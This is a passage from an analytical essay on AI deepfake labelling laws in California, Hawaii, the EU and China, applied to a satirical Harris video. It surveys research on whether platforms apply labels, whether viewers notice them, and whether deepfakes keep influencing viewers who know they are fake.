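| California AB 2839 | A reasonable person | Someone manipulated this for satire or parody | Held unconstitutional; injunction protects three plaintiffs |
| Hawaii Act 191 | A reasonable viewer or listener | Someone manipulated this, and the events did not occur | Held unconstitutional; enforcement blocked |
| New Mexico HB 182 | Nobody's | Someone made or manipulated this with AI | In force, under challenge |
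| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | A person in the foreseeable audience | Someone made or manipulated this with AI | In force |

Only Hawaii's notice would have told viewers directly that the event never happened.

### The Harris video and its unlabelled copy

Deployers don't have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August 2026, so suppose Kohls makes the Harris video today. Suppose also that California and Hawaii can still enforce their laws.

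On Judge Mendez's reading, AB 2839 covers the original video because the cloned voice appears authentic. The title doesn't help Kohls, since the notice has to be part of the video. Act 191 would probably treat it the same way if a court followed Judge Park and focused on realism. A judge who applied *Farah*'s well-informed reader standard would probably find the video an obvious parody, in which case neither law would apply.

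Musk's copy is easier to bring within both laws because it dropped the title that labelled the video a parody. Californians who received it could sue him for republishing it, and Hawaii's definition of distribution covers conveying information "by any means". The California injunction protects Kohls, who labelled the video, but does not mention Musk. On paper, the state could still enforce AB 2839 against Musk, though he could ask a court to follow Judge Mendez.

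The EU rule covers Kohls only if he acts professionally. Regular income from an activity is enough, and his lawyers say that commentators like him depend on their viewership for a living. Posting from California doesn't exempt him, because the Commission treats anyone who posts on the open internet as foreseeing an audience in the EU. The voice in his video closely resembles a real politician's, and he should expect a public account to reach viewers who have never heard of him, so the video is probably a deepfake.

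It is less clear whether the video is *evidently* satirical. The exaggerated script and the title suggest that it is, but the accurate voice and reused campaign footage could leave some viewers unsure. The answer affects only how discreet the disclosure may be. Either way, the word PARODY would not be enough, because the law requires Kohls to disclose that the content is artificial, and a parody could use a human impressionist. Knowing that the video is a parody would still be more useful to viewers than knowing that it is artificial.

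Article 50(4) does not require anyone to label Musk's stripped repost. Musk did not use AI to make the video, so he is not its deployer, and X only hosted it. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

Kohls has to plan for the audience he can foresee, which on X includes people who see reposts. But the Commission also lets deployers rely on a platform's own labelling tool, and a label added that way might not carry over when someone else posts the clip. A notice within the video would have reached Musk's audience as well.

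China's rule does cover copies. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate such content must add a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Under Article 6, platforms must check the metadata of what users post and add a conspicuous notice if they find the hidden label. If they find none, the notice describes the content as possibly AI-made when the uploader declares that it is, or as suspected AI-made when the platform detects traces of AI. Article 10 requires users to declare AI-made content when they post it and forbids anyone to maliciously remove or conceal the labels. A copy like Musk's would therefore get a new notice if its metadata survived. These duties on platforms and users don't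 depend on what a viewer would believe, and the Measures contain no exception for satire.

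## Whether labels are present, noticed and understood

China's rule requires platforms to check a copy like Musk's for a machine-readable marking. If they find none, they have to rely on the uploader's declaration or other traces of AI. Platforms often remove the marking themselves. Auditors have measured fairly well how often labels appear, but the evidence on whether viewers notice and understand them is more limited. It comes mostly from small experiments with news articles, still images and advertisements, and very little concerns political video or satire.

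### How often platforms label AI-made posts

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested whether platforms label AI-generated content by publishing 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, or 33 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Platforms missed labels partly because companies record AI origin in different ways. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained that Meta AI wrote the information into a metadata field that Instagram recognized, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not check.

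Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran a broader audit in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram had labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8 and X 7 of 17. Instagram may have improved since March, but 17 files is a small sample, and Indicator had found that labelling also depended on the tool and the device.

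Upload tests are close to a best case, because the files come straight from the generator. In this test, 15 of the 17 files still contained a detectable marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 posts already in circulation, searching in August 2026 for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with some words about AI. Annotators checked a sample of 500 against the European Commission's deepfake criteria. Among the 400 sampled posts from the searches on sensitive topics, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14, or 33 percent, carried a platform's AI label. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be from about 20 to 47 percent.

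The true labeling rate may be even lower than 33 percent. The annotators counted a post as artificial only if they could see clear signs of it, and five posts that they could not identify as artificial turned out to have an AI label. They probably also missed convincing fakes that had no label, which are the ones that most need labels. The deepfakes they did find had a median of 160,000 views.

Deepfakes found through AI-related keywords had labels much more often than others, so labels are most common on posts that already contain another clue. Creators who mention AI in a caption may also be more willing to declare it, or less likely to remove the marking.

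Some labels are also hard to see. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 40 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, one or two taps away, while TikTok and X displayed all of theirs directly. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality (2025)*, an audit of TikTok and Instagram by AI Forensics, found no label on 58 percent of TikTok's AI content in one collection and 41 percent in another. It also found that creators' own disclosures, in hashtags or descriptions, were often out of view. On Instagram, the audit found only 13 AI-made posts among the top search results, and three of them had a label.

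### Copies

Platforms usually learn that a file is AI-made from its machine-readable marking. One common type is Content Credentials, a signed record of how the file was made and edited. The Washington Post tested whether platforms preserve this record, and none of those it tested did, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube indicated that the test video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

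Rijsbosch and colleagues repeated this kind of test by downloading their own uploads. Most of the original markings were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file, so another platform could in principle recognize a clip saved from TikTok. Other platforms could therefore use TikTok's method to preserve labels across copies.

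When a repost has been stripped of its embedded label, the next platform may find nothing in the file to show that it is AI-made. The platform then has to rely on the person reposting it, who may not know, or on software that judges the picture and sound.

Platforms are taking on some of the labelling themselves while also making users more responsible for it. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was testing automatic detection and tagging of posts that may be AI-made. In December, Meta put more of the work on users. Facebook is changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content (*Facebook expands AI disclosures*, Hutchinson, 2026), and Instagram is making creators more responsible for labelling (*Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson, 2026). A satirist who leaves off the label to protect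 a joke may now reach fewer people.

### Who looks at the label

Advertisers have long placed small notices on *native advertising*, paid content that imitates the articles around it. In "Going Native" (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people an example, and only about 7 percent recognized it as advertising, although it was labelled. More people recognized it when the notice appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the article and used a plain word such as "advertising".

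AI labels may do better, since they are newer and the subject is on people's minds. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, recorded the eye movements of people reading AI-assisted news on a research campus in Amsterdam. Half saw a one-line disclosure above the article, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool", and half saw a paragraph about how editors had used the tool. The researchers told everyone to read the disclosure first, but 6 of the 40 participants (15 percent) said afterwards that they had not noticed or not read it in at least one session. These participants knew a lot about AI and had been told to read the notice, so the rate among people scrolling on a phone is very likely higher.

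Readers who saw a one-line AI disclosure spent about 19 percent longer looking at the page than those who saw a paragraph-long one. Prajod and colleagues think the short notice made people wonder what the AI had done and search the article for signs of it. But they measured eye movements over the whole page, not on the notice itself, and different people saw the two versions. Six participants said readers would probably skip the longer disclosure, as they skip cookie banners.

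Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, measured attention to the label directly. In June 2025, they tested 60 students at a high school in Henan, China. The students saw social media posts with AI-generated news pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw "Image is AI-generated" below the post, and a third saw a longer notice that the AI had learned from a large number of images, ending "Please carefully discern".

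The students looked longer at the short label than at the long one, but Chen's team measured looking time relative to the label's size, which could favor a shorter text. The students also viewed the whole post longer when it had the short label, for 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds without a label and 2.3 seconds with the long one. They asked for simple wording in an eye-catching spot rather than in a corner of the page. But most of the Amsterdam readers preferred the detailed version, and many wanted a short notice they could expand.

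Labels can draw attention away from the content. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people portraits marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all. Labels did not change how quickly people first fixed their gaze, but they led to more and shorter fixations without adding to the total viewing time, so attention was spread more thinly. Brain recordings differed when the label was wrong, which suggests that people noticed something was off. The researchers nevertheless conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a false label. Their experiment is not a strong test of this, because they chose AI portraits that earlier participants reliably thought looked artificial.

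Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) report in *The Cost of Transparency*, an early-stage paper on three laboratory experiments, that AI labels on advertisements attract early glances and draw attention away from the persuasive parts. Yoo and Park (2026) found in *AI Disclosure in Advertising* that a disclosure on Instagram-style advertisements moved people's attention from the model's face to the product. A label that draws viewers away from a face could weaken a parody that depends on an impression, though neither paper tested comedy.

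These experiments show that people can notice an AI label when they sit at a monitor with little else to do. They don't measure how often people notice one in a crowded feed.

### What viewers take the wording to mean

Researchers distinguish *process labels* such as "AI-generated," which describe how someone made the content, from *harm labels* such as "Misleading" and "Manipulated," which warn that it may mislead. A parody made with AI deserves a process label, but its maker and its target disagree about whether it also deserves a harm label.

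Earlier work summarized in *That's another doom I haven't thought about (2025)*, a user study of image labels, found that people associate "AI Generated" with how content was made, but take "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead them. California's compulsory notice would have required satirists to state that their video "has been manipulated", the more accusing wording, while also identifying it as satire. Labels can also be unclear. *Signals of Provenance (2025)*, an interview study with sighted and blind users, reproduces a TikTok label that reads "Creator labeled as AI-generated", which a hurried viewer could take to mean that the creator is artificial.

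It is less certain that the stronger words work better. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, ICWSM 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One fake showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six fakes, reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". For each post, the researchers asked "Did the event shown in the image above actually take place?" This is nearly the question a court asks about a parody, and it is more useful here than asking whether a picture looks artificial.

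On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic), each label lowered the average rating of a fake by about 0.09, although the researchers had expected "Misleading" to work better. The smaller print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the experiment compared an AI notice with an AI notice plus a warning, and the warning had no measurable additional effect. In an earlier American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, which Pawelczyk and colleagues use for comparison, "Manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". That study used only misleading images, a stronger harm label and an audience from 2023.

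A drop of 0.09 is modest for a label meant to stop people from believing in an event that never happened. Some participants already doubted the pictures, some may have missed the label, and others may have decided that an AI picture could still illustrate a real event. That last inference is reasonable, because news sites do use generated illustrations and the label doesn't rule out that Tyson really held up the flag.

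More detail can make labels clearer without making them more effective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 students AI images with one of three labels. The shortest read "AI-generated", and the longest added the model's name, a description and a warning that the image might not show real events. Students rated the longest label about 0.7 points clearer on a five-point scale, but it did not change how much they believed the images or how likely they were to like or share them. Every AI image had a label, so the experiment can't show how having a label compares with having none. In their comments, 15 percent of the students wanted to know an image's purpose, such as satire or education, which a standard AI label doesn't include.

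The timing of a label also matters, at least in advertising. Kerim and colleagues report that stronger wording about automation made advertisements seem less authentic, and that showing the label before the advertisement increased the effect. If comedy works the same way, satirists who object to notices at the start have good reason to.

### What happens to unlabelled posts

People who expect platforms to label fakes may also trust an unlabelled post more than they otherwise would. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found this "implied truth effect" when some headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings. Belief in headlines without a warning rose by roughly a third as much as belief in headlines with one fell.

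Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for the same effect with AI labels and found a statistically significant spillover. Participants who had seen labels rated unlabelled pictures 0.019 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, about one-fifth of the direct effect.

The spillover was clearest for real photographs, where belief rose by 0.024, an improvement. Belief in unlabelled fakes rose by 0.011, but neither that rise nor the difference between the two increases was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to settle whether labels make unlabelled fakes more believable, as critics worry.

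Suppose that they do, and that the increase equals the overall spillover of 0.019. Labelling a share *s* of a platform's fakes then lowers average belief in fakes when 0.091 × *s* is greater than 0.019 × (1 − *s*), which happens once *s* exceeds about 17 percent. With the smaller figure for unlabelled fakes, 0.011, the threshold is about 11 percent. The 33 percent that Rijsbosch and colleagues found is above both thresholds, while Instagram's 14 percent in March 2026 fell between them. This assumes that spillover stays the same however many labels people see, but it more likely grows as people come to rely on them.

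Labels can also mislead people about content that involves no AI. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, summarizes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which AI labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with generated images. But participants also found false claims easier to believe when a human-made picture accompanied them, and they doubted true claims that came with a labelled AI image. They treated a label about how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim was true. The Henan students described similar mistakes in interviews, taking unlabelled AI content for human work and doubting labelled content too much.

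A parody with a human impressionist would carry no AI label, however accurate the impression. Viewers who rely on labels might therefore trust it more than the same script read by a cloned voice.

### Satire flags and the joke

A label could tell viewers that a piece is satire. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen compared such a label with other warnings in "Flagging Facebook Falsehoods" (2019). Participants saw inaccurate political posts with a flag from fact-checkers, a flag from other users, or a notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humor. In the first of their two studies, with 218 people, only the humor notice reduced belief and the intention to share, and it worked best on people already inclined to believe the post.

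The humor notice may have an advantage because it accuses nobody. A reader told that fact-checkers dispute a story she likes can blame the fact-checkers, but she would find it harder to argue with a publisher who admits to joking. The result doesn't prove that fact-checkers' flags fail. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that many other experiments have found them effective, and 218 people is a small sample to divide among several flags. The result gives more support to satirists who label their own work, as Kohls did, than to those whom a court allows to leave the label out.

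Little direct evidence supports or contradicts the claim that a compulsory notice would "kill the joke". The drop in sharing intentions is ambiguous. Some people may have wanted to share the post only while they thought it was true, and the flag is meant to prevent those shares. Others may have thought that a flagged joke was no longer worth passing on. One of the two creators LeeYouk interviewed in a preliminary study had not disclosed AI edits to magazine images, fearing that people would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. To test the judges' claim, a researcher would have to show the same parody with and without a notice, placed before, during or after the video, and ask viewers how funny it was. No such experiment seems to exist. Chen, Wang and colleagues listed satirical memes among the content that future label research should cover.

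### How 60, 40 and 80 percent become 19

Suppose an AI-made parody spreads in many copies, and 60 percent of them carry a label stating that the event never happened. Of the people who see a labelled copy, 40 percent notice the label, and 80 percent of those understand it. If 100,000 people watch, spread evenly over the copies, then 60,000 see a labelled copy, 24,000 notice the label, and 19,200, or about 19 percent of the audience, understand it.

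The figures are illustrative. The 60 percent is close to the result of the 2026 upload test, but the other two are guesses, and most real AI labels convey less than this one. The calculation is mainly useful for comparing remedies. If every copy had a label, 32 percent of viewers would be informed. If coverage stayed at 60 percent but twice as many viewers noticed the label, 38 percent would be informed. A law that puts an icon on every copy may therefore inform fewer viewers than a more prominent notice on fewer copies.

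Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if each one describes the people who got past the previous step, and figures from separate studies seldom do. Some copies also get far more views than others. If somebody like Musk posts an unlabelled copy, and the labelled 60 percent of copies therefore get only 10 percent of the views, the label informs about 3 percent of viewers. People who already suspect a clip are probably more likely to look for a label, so some of the 19,200 would have recognized the parody without it.

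## Whether knowing it is fake removes the effect

Of the 100,000 viewers in that example, about 19,200 ended up understanding that the event never happened. That understanding would satisfy a court, and a labelling law could do nothing more for these viewers. But knowing the event never happened protects them only if it changes what they go on to think, and Farid doubted that it would with the Harris video.

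Psychologists first studied this problem in written news. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), people read a series of bulletins about a warehouse fire. An early bulletin mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas for the fire. This is *continued influence*, in which information affects people's judgment even after they learn and accept that it is false. The usual explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story, in this case a fire without a cause. Readers were less likely to blame the paint and gas when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson.

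### Two fabricated confessions

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens with video. Earlier deepfake experiments had mostly used a satirical clip that participants might already have seen, and none had a control group to show what people would think without the fake. Clark and Lewandowsky made their own videos and registered their hypotheses in advance.

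Their first two experiments used a video of John Carter, an invented local official who appears to have been secretly filmed in a bar. In the transcript accompanying *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier draft by Clark and Lewandowsky, Carter admits taking money, asks what the point of his job is "if you can't take the odd bribe", and says the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. The researchers filmed an actor and used software to replace his face with another man's. The control group saw the original footage with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

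Before watching the deepfake, some viewers saw a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others in the second experiment saw a generic warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning. Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The researchers labelled the midpoint "impossible to say", which is the right answer for someone whose only evidence is a fake.

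In the first experiment, with 175 Americans, people who had read the specific warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. Of those who had read the warning, 53 percent called him guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 12 percent of the control group. They also thought him less suitable for public office.

The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added the comparisons needed to measure how much a warning helps.

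| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, genuine video | Called Carter guilty because of the deepfake | Called Carter guilty because of the genuine video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Generic | 0.73 | 1.49 | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 | 47.1% | 65.8% |

The control group's rating was −0.29, and 10.4 percent of that group called Carter guilty because of what they saw. Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as a real recording and raised the rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, 37 percent of that increase, or 0.91 points, remained. A label that removes nearly two-thirds of the damage is worth having, but lawmakers who rely on disclosure seem to expect more from it.

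The generic warning lowered the guilt rating almost as much, but it did not make viewers more likely to say the video was a deepfake. It also lowered the rating for the genuine video. The warning seems to have made people doubt whatever they were watching, so Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings.

The third experiment had 223 participants in the UK and used an AI-generated video of Amelia Palmer, an invented vegan influencer, made from a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story. In the video, Palmer apologizes to her followers because somebody saw her eating a burger. People who had read the specific warning rated their belief that she ate the burger at 1.04, compared with 2.00 among people who saw a genuine version without a warning. Every group saw a confession, so the only baseline is the midpoint of the scale.

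The most important results concern viewers who accepted that the video was fake, about half of whom still relied on it to call Carter guilty. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said it was a deepfake. Their average guilt rating was 0.87, the same as for all warned viewers, and 54 percent relied on the video. In the second, 47 people who had read either warning accepted that the video was fake. Their average rating was 0.43, and 45 percent relied on the video. In the third, only 30 people accepted that it was fake. Their average rating was 0.67, and half relied on the video.

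Subtracting the control groups' percentages in the first two experiments leaves 34 to 42 percent. If that range held for the 19,200 informed viewers, roughly 6,600 to 8,000 would still treat the fake as evidence.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

People who "accepted" that the video was fake were not necessarily certain of it. Clark and Lewandowsky coded "maybe", "probably" and "definitely" as one category, so the group appears to include people who only leaned toward thinking it was fake. It is reasonable for the video to still have some influence on them. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an official like Carter takes bribes, and a genuine confession would raise that to 95 percent. If she is certain that the confession is fake, she should go back to 20 percent. If she takes the warning into account but is only 80 percent sure, she should end up at 35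 percent (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 95).

The attention check may also have inflated the result. Viewers of the deepfake had to remember where Carter said he had hidden the money, and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong, 29 people in the first experiment and 49 in the second. The check would probably have excluded anyone who believed the warning and stopped listening, and the warning protected those people best.

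Clark and Lewandowsky raise a further problem with their own study, which they call "nested fiction". John Carter does not exist, so participants were judging a fictional man from a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as people watching a crime film consider the murderer guilty although they know the film is invented. Nothing in participants' written explanations suggested this, which is somewhat reassuring, but people seldom write down an assumption they don't know they are making.

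*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, addressed some of these doubts with two experiments that each had 1,250 UK participants and included everyone's answers. Participants read a briefing about an invented hit-and-run, and most then saw a deepfake of a woman on a local podcast who named a politician, Christian Whittaker, as the driver. Viewers who were warned about the deepfake thought Whittaker less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but in both experiments they still thought him guiltier than people who had read only the briefing.

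In the second of these experiments, a voice-over introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced the effect, but even combined with the warning it removed only about half. Since the warning described the content as "likely to be false", some of the remaining effect may again reflect reasonable doubt about whether it was false.

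Spearing and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the warehouse fire. The briefing described a serious crash and offered no other suspect, so people who dismissed the witness had no account of who was driving. If that is right, continued influence should be weaker for most parodies, since nobody needs to explain why, for example, Kamala Harris did not record an advertisement insulting herself. It should be stronger when a parody offers an explanation for a real mystery, such as why a council moved a road.

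### Real politicians and fact-checks

Michael Hameleers and three colleagues tested deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in three surveys over a week in 2021. Americans saw either a genuine address or a fake in which Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathizes with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

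Viewers in both countries found the fakes much less believable than the genuine addresses, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. They fell most among people who had supported the two politicians, because opponents already rated them so low that their ratings could hardly fall further.

Some participants read a fact-check straight after the video, which made them even less likely to believe the footage but did not restore the politician's reputation. Another group read media literacy tips beforehand, which had almost no effect. Seeing the fake twice worsened the damage among Americans but did not make the claims more believable. By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded in both countries.

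The recovery is good news for someone who sees a fake once, but viewers of a popular clip may see it many times, and the American result for repeated viewing suggests they would recover more slowly. On the other hand, the researchers used voice actors and their videos had visible glitches, so many viewers probably had doubts from the first seconds.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made participants less likely to say they would vote for him. Crudely edited videos did as much harm as those made with AI. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

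The difference may come from what the fact-checks corrected. Petrova describes the ones in the Pelosi and Buma experiment as point-by-point refutations of the statements in the videos. Proving that the fake Pelosi was wrong about the Capitol riot doesn't show that the real Pelosi never said it, and may even imply that she did. A fact-check showing that there was no corruption clears the politician directly. This is only a guess, since the two studies also differed in their politicians and designs, but it gives fact-checkers a reason to begin with "she never said this" and address the content later.

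A fake can also influence viewers who distrust it without having been warned. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians either a genuine video of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, or one of three misleading versions. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still left them with a false belief about her and a worse impression of her as a politician.

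### Labels on arguments

Labels do much less to reduce the persuasiveness of written arguments. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it.

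The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error was a little under 2 points each way, so a label might still reduce a message's effect by up to about a fifth, but the data rule out a label eliminating the effect.

Two features of the experiment favored that result. The label called the AI an expert, which few people would say of a deepfake, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages. Also, 31 percent of people who saw no label already assumed an AI had written the message. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and note that attitudes to AI may change.

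*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a British experiment in which labeling a news article as AI-generated slightly reduced its credibility. The 3,861 adults were drawn at random from a panel recruited by postal address, so the results describe the British public better than those of a volunteer panel would. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, and half saw a line at the end identifying it as generated by ChatGPT.

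The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of the range, and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not measurably change support for basic income or general concern about misinformation. The result for support is weaker than it looks because everyone read an article and nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the study could not show whether the article changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, the label had no persuasion to undo. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for people's views before and after the message.

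These results are compatible with the deepfake experiments because a label about origin gives people little reason to reject an argument, but should lead them to disregard a fake recording of an event entirely. A recording is evidence because of how it was made. Carter's confession would count against him because a camera captured him confessing, but if software put his face in the video, it proves nothing about him. An argument for paying student athletes offers reasons that a reader can weigh without knowing who wrote them.

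On this view, the Americans who ignored the AI label on a policy message were behaving sensibly, but the viewers who convicted Carter on footage they knew was fake were not. The same label can be useless on the policy message and too weak on the footage.

Much real content falls between the two. Readers take some of the facts in a policy article on trust, and the author matters for those facts. This may be why the British readers trusted the article a little less without changing their minds about the policy. A generated news picture implies that something happened, but a reader may have other reasons to believe it did. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels modestly reduced belief in the claims that AI images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

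Kohls's video falsely shows Harris admitting that she can't run the country, and it also argues that she was a poor candidate. A perfect label would keep viewers from believing the admission was real but leave the argument intact. Kohls would have little basis for objecting, since by his account he meant only to make the argument.

### Facts picked up from stories

People who read fiction know that its events are invented, but they still expect much of the background to be true. For "Learning Facts from Fiction" (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had participants read short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false, and then take a general-knowledge test. Participants gave some of the errors as answers and often believed they had known them before the experiment. In a later study by Marsh and Lisa Fazio (2006), warning readers that the stories contained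 errors did not reduce how often they repeated them. Readers repeated fewer errors, but still some, when they had to press a key each time they noticed one.

The effect can also grow. In "Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time" (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story containing false claims about real-world topics or an unrelated story. The false claims were persuasive immediately, and more persuasive in the group that answered two weeks later. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but certainty was back to normal after two weeks. One explanation is the *sleeper effect*, in which people remember a claim but forget that it came from an unreliable source.

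Pelosi's reputation, in contrast, recovered within days. People already know a lot about a famous politician, which probably pulls their opinion back to where it was. They have no similar knowledge to correct a minor detail they had never thought about before.

This suggests a risk that neither courts nor labelling laws address. In the satirical clip described earlier, a council leader says she moved a road to spare her brother's house. A viewer who recognizes the satire won't believe she made the speech, but when the road is in the news two months later, he may remember something about a brother's house. The AI label was accurate and he understood it, but it didn't cover whether she has a brother. Even Hawaii's notice that the conduct shown did not occur would have left that question open.

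### Satire is supposed to change minds

A satirist could fairly reply that all this evidence shows parody working as intended, since its makers want viewers to think less of the target. A law that counted every fall in a politician's ratings as harm would be most likely to punish the most effective satire.

The reply holds for lasting opinions but not for lasting belief in a false event. Someone who knows that Harris never recorded the advertisement, and now thinks less of her because the script's arguments were persuasive, has changed her mind in an ordinary political way. Someone else may know the same thing and still be left with a sense that Harris once admitted to being incompetent. Unlike the first person, she could not defend her opinion without mentioning the video, because that opinion depends on something that never happened.

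Experiments rarely separate these two people. Clark and Lewandowsky asked about guilt, which concerns an event, and about Carter's suitability for office, which is a matter of opinion. But the bribe was the only argument participants had against him.

The Pelosi experiment measured opinion, and two of its results suggest that some of the effect came from viewers half-believing the event had happened. Americans who saw the fake did not become more sympathetic to the Capitol riot, so it did not persuade them as an argument. It also hurt Pelosi most among her supporters, who had the most reason to mind if she had really said it. Dan's experiment supports the same interpretation, since text-only fakes did not cause the substantial damage that the videos did. Still, viewers may simply have disliked seeing a familiar face say ugly things, even if they believed none of it.

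A better test would compare a cloned-voice parody with a signed opinion column that makes the same criticisms. If the parody lowered opinions of the target more than the column did, and the difference came from people who later misremembered the parodied event as real, that would be a kind of harm the satirist's reply does not cover. A difference among people who remembered correctly might only mean that jokes persuade better than columns.

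None of these deepfake experiments used comedy. Clark and Lewandowsky avoided it because they were unsure whether reactions to a satirical deepfake would carry over to serious ones. It is equally unclear whether findings from serious deepfakes apply to satire. A comic tone might keep viewers aware that the video is invented, or it might stop them from examining what they take away from it.

Another limitation is that most of these experiments used invented people. Viewers knew nothing about Carter or Whittaker except what the researchers had told them, so one video had an unusually strong influence. The results are therefore a poor guide to fakes of presidents, but a better one to fakes of teachers or local officials, whom most viewers also know little about. Most participants came from paid online panels, and the warnings appeared alone on the screen before the video began. A warning would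 probably have less effect in a social media feed, where people often miss labels.

The experiments also covered short periods. Clark and Lewandowsky asked their questions as soon as the video ended, and Hameleers's team followed people for a week, whereas the Harris video appeared 102 days before the election.

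## Dividing responsibility among maker, sharer, platform and audience

Experiments can show that some viewers take generated fiction for fact, and that others know it is fiction but are influenced by it anyway. They can't show who ought to have prevented this. People who argue about it often assume that any responsibility assigned to the viewer reduces the maker's share. That is right for *legal liability*, at least where it means paying compensation. A court can make one defendant pay 70 percent of the damages and another 30 percent, and the shares have to add up. *Blame* doesn't have to be divided this way, since two burglars who steal a television together are each fully to blame. A *duty to correct* can fall on somebody who did nothing wrong but who knows that people are mistaken and can reach them.

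### What listeners answer for

The most developed argument for holding the audience responsible comes from the ethics of lying. A speaker who misleads without lying says something true to convey something false. In Berstler's example from *What's the Good of Language*, Judith finds her brother's cake disgusting and tells him, "This is the best dessert I've had all week." Her statement is true because her only other dessert that week was a burned baking experiment.

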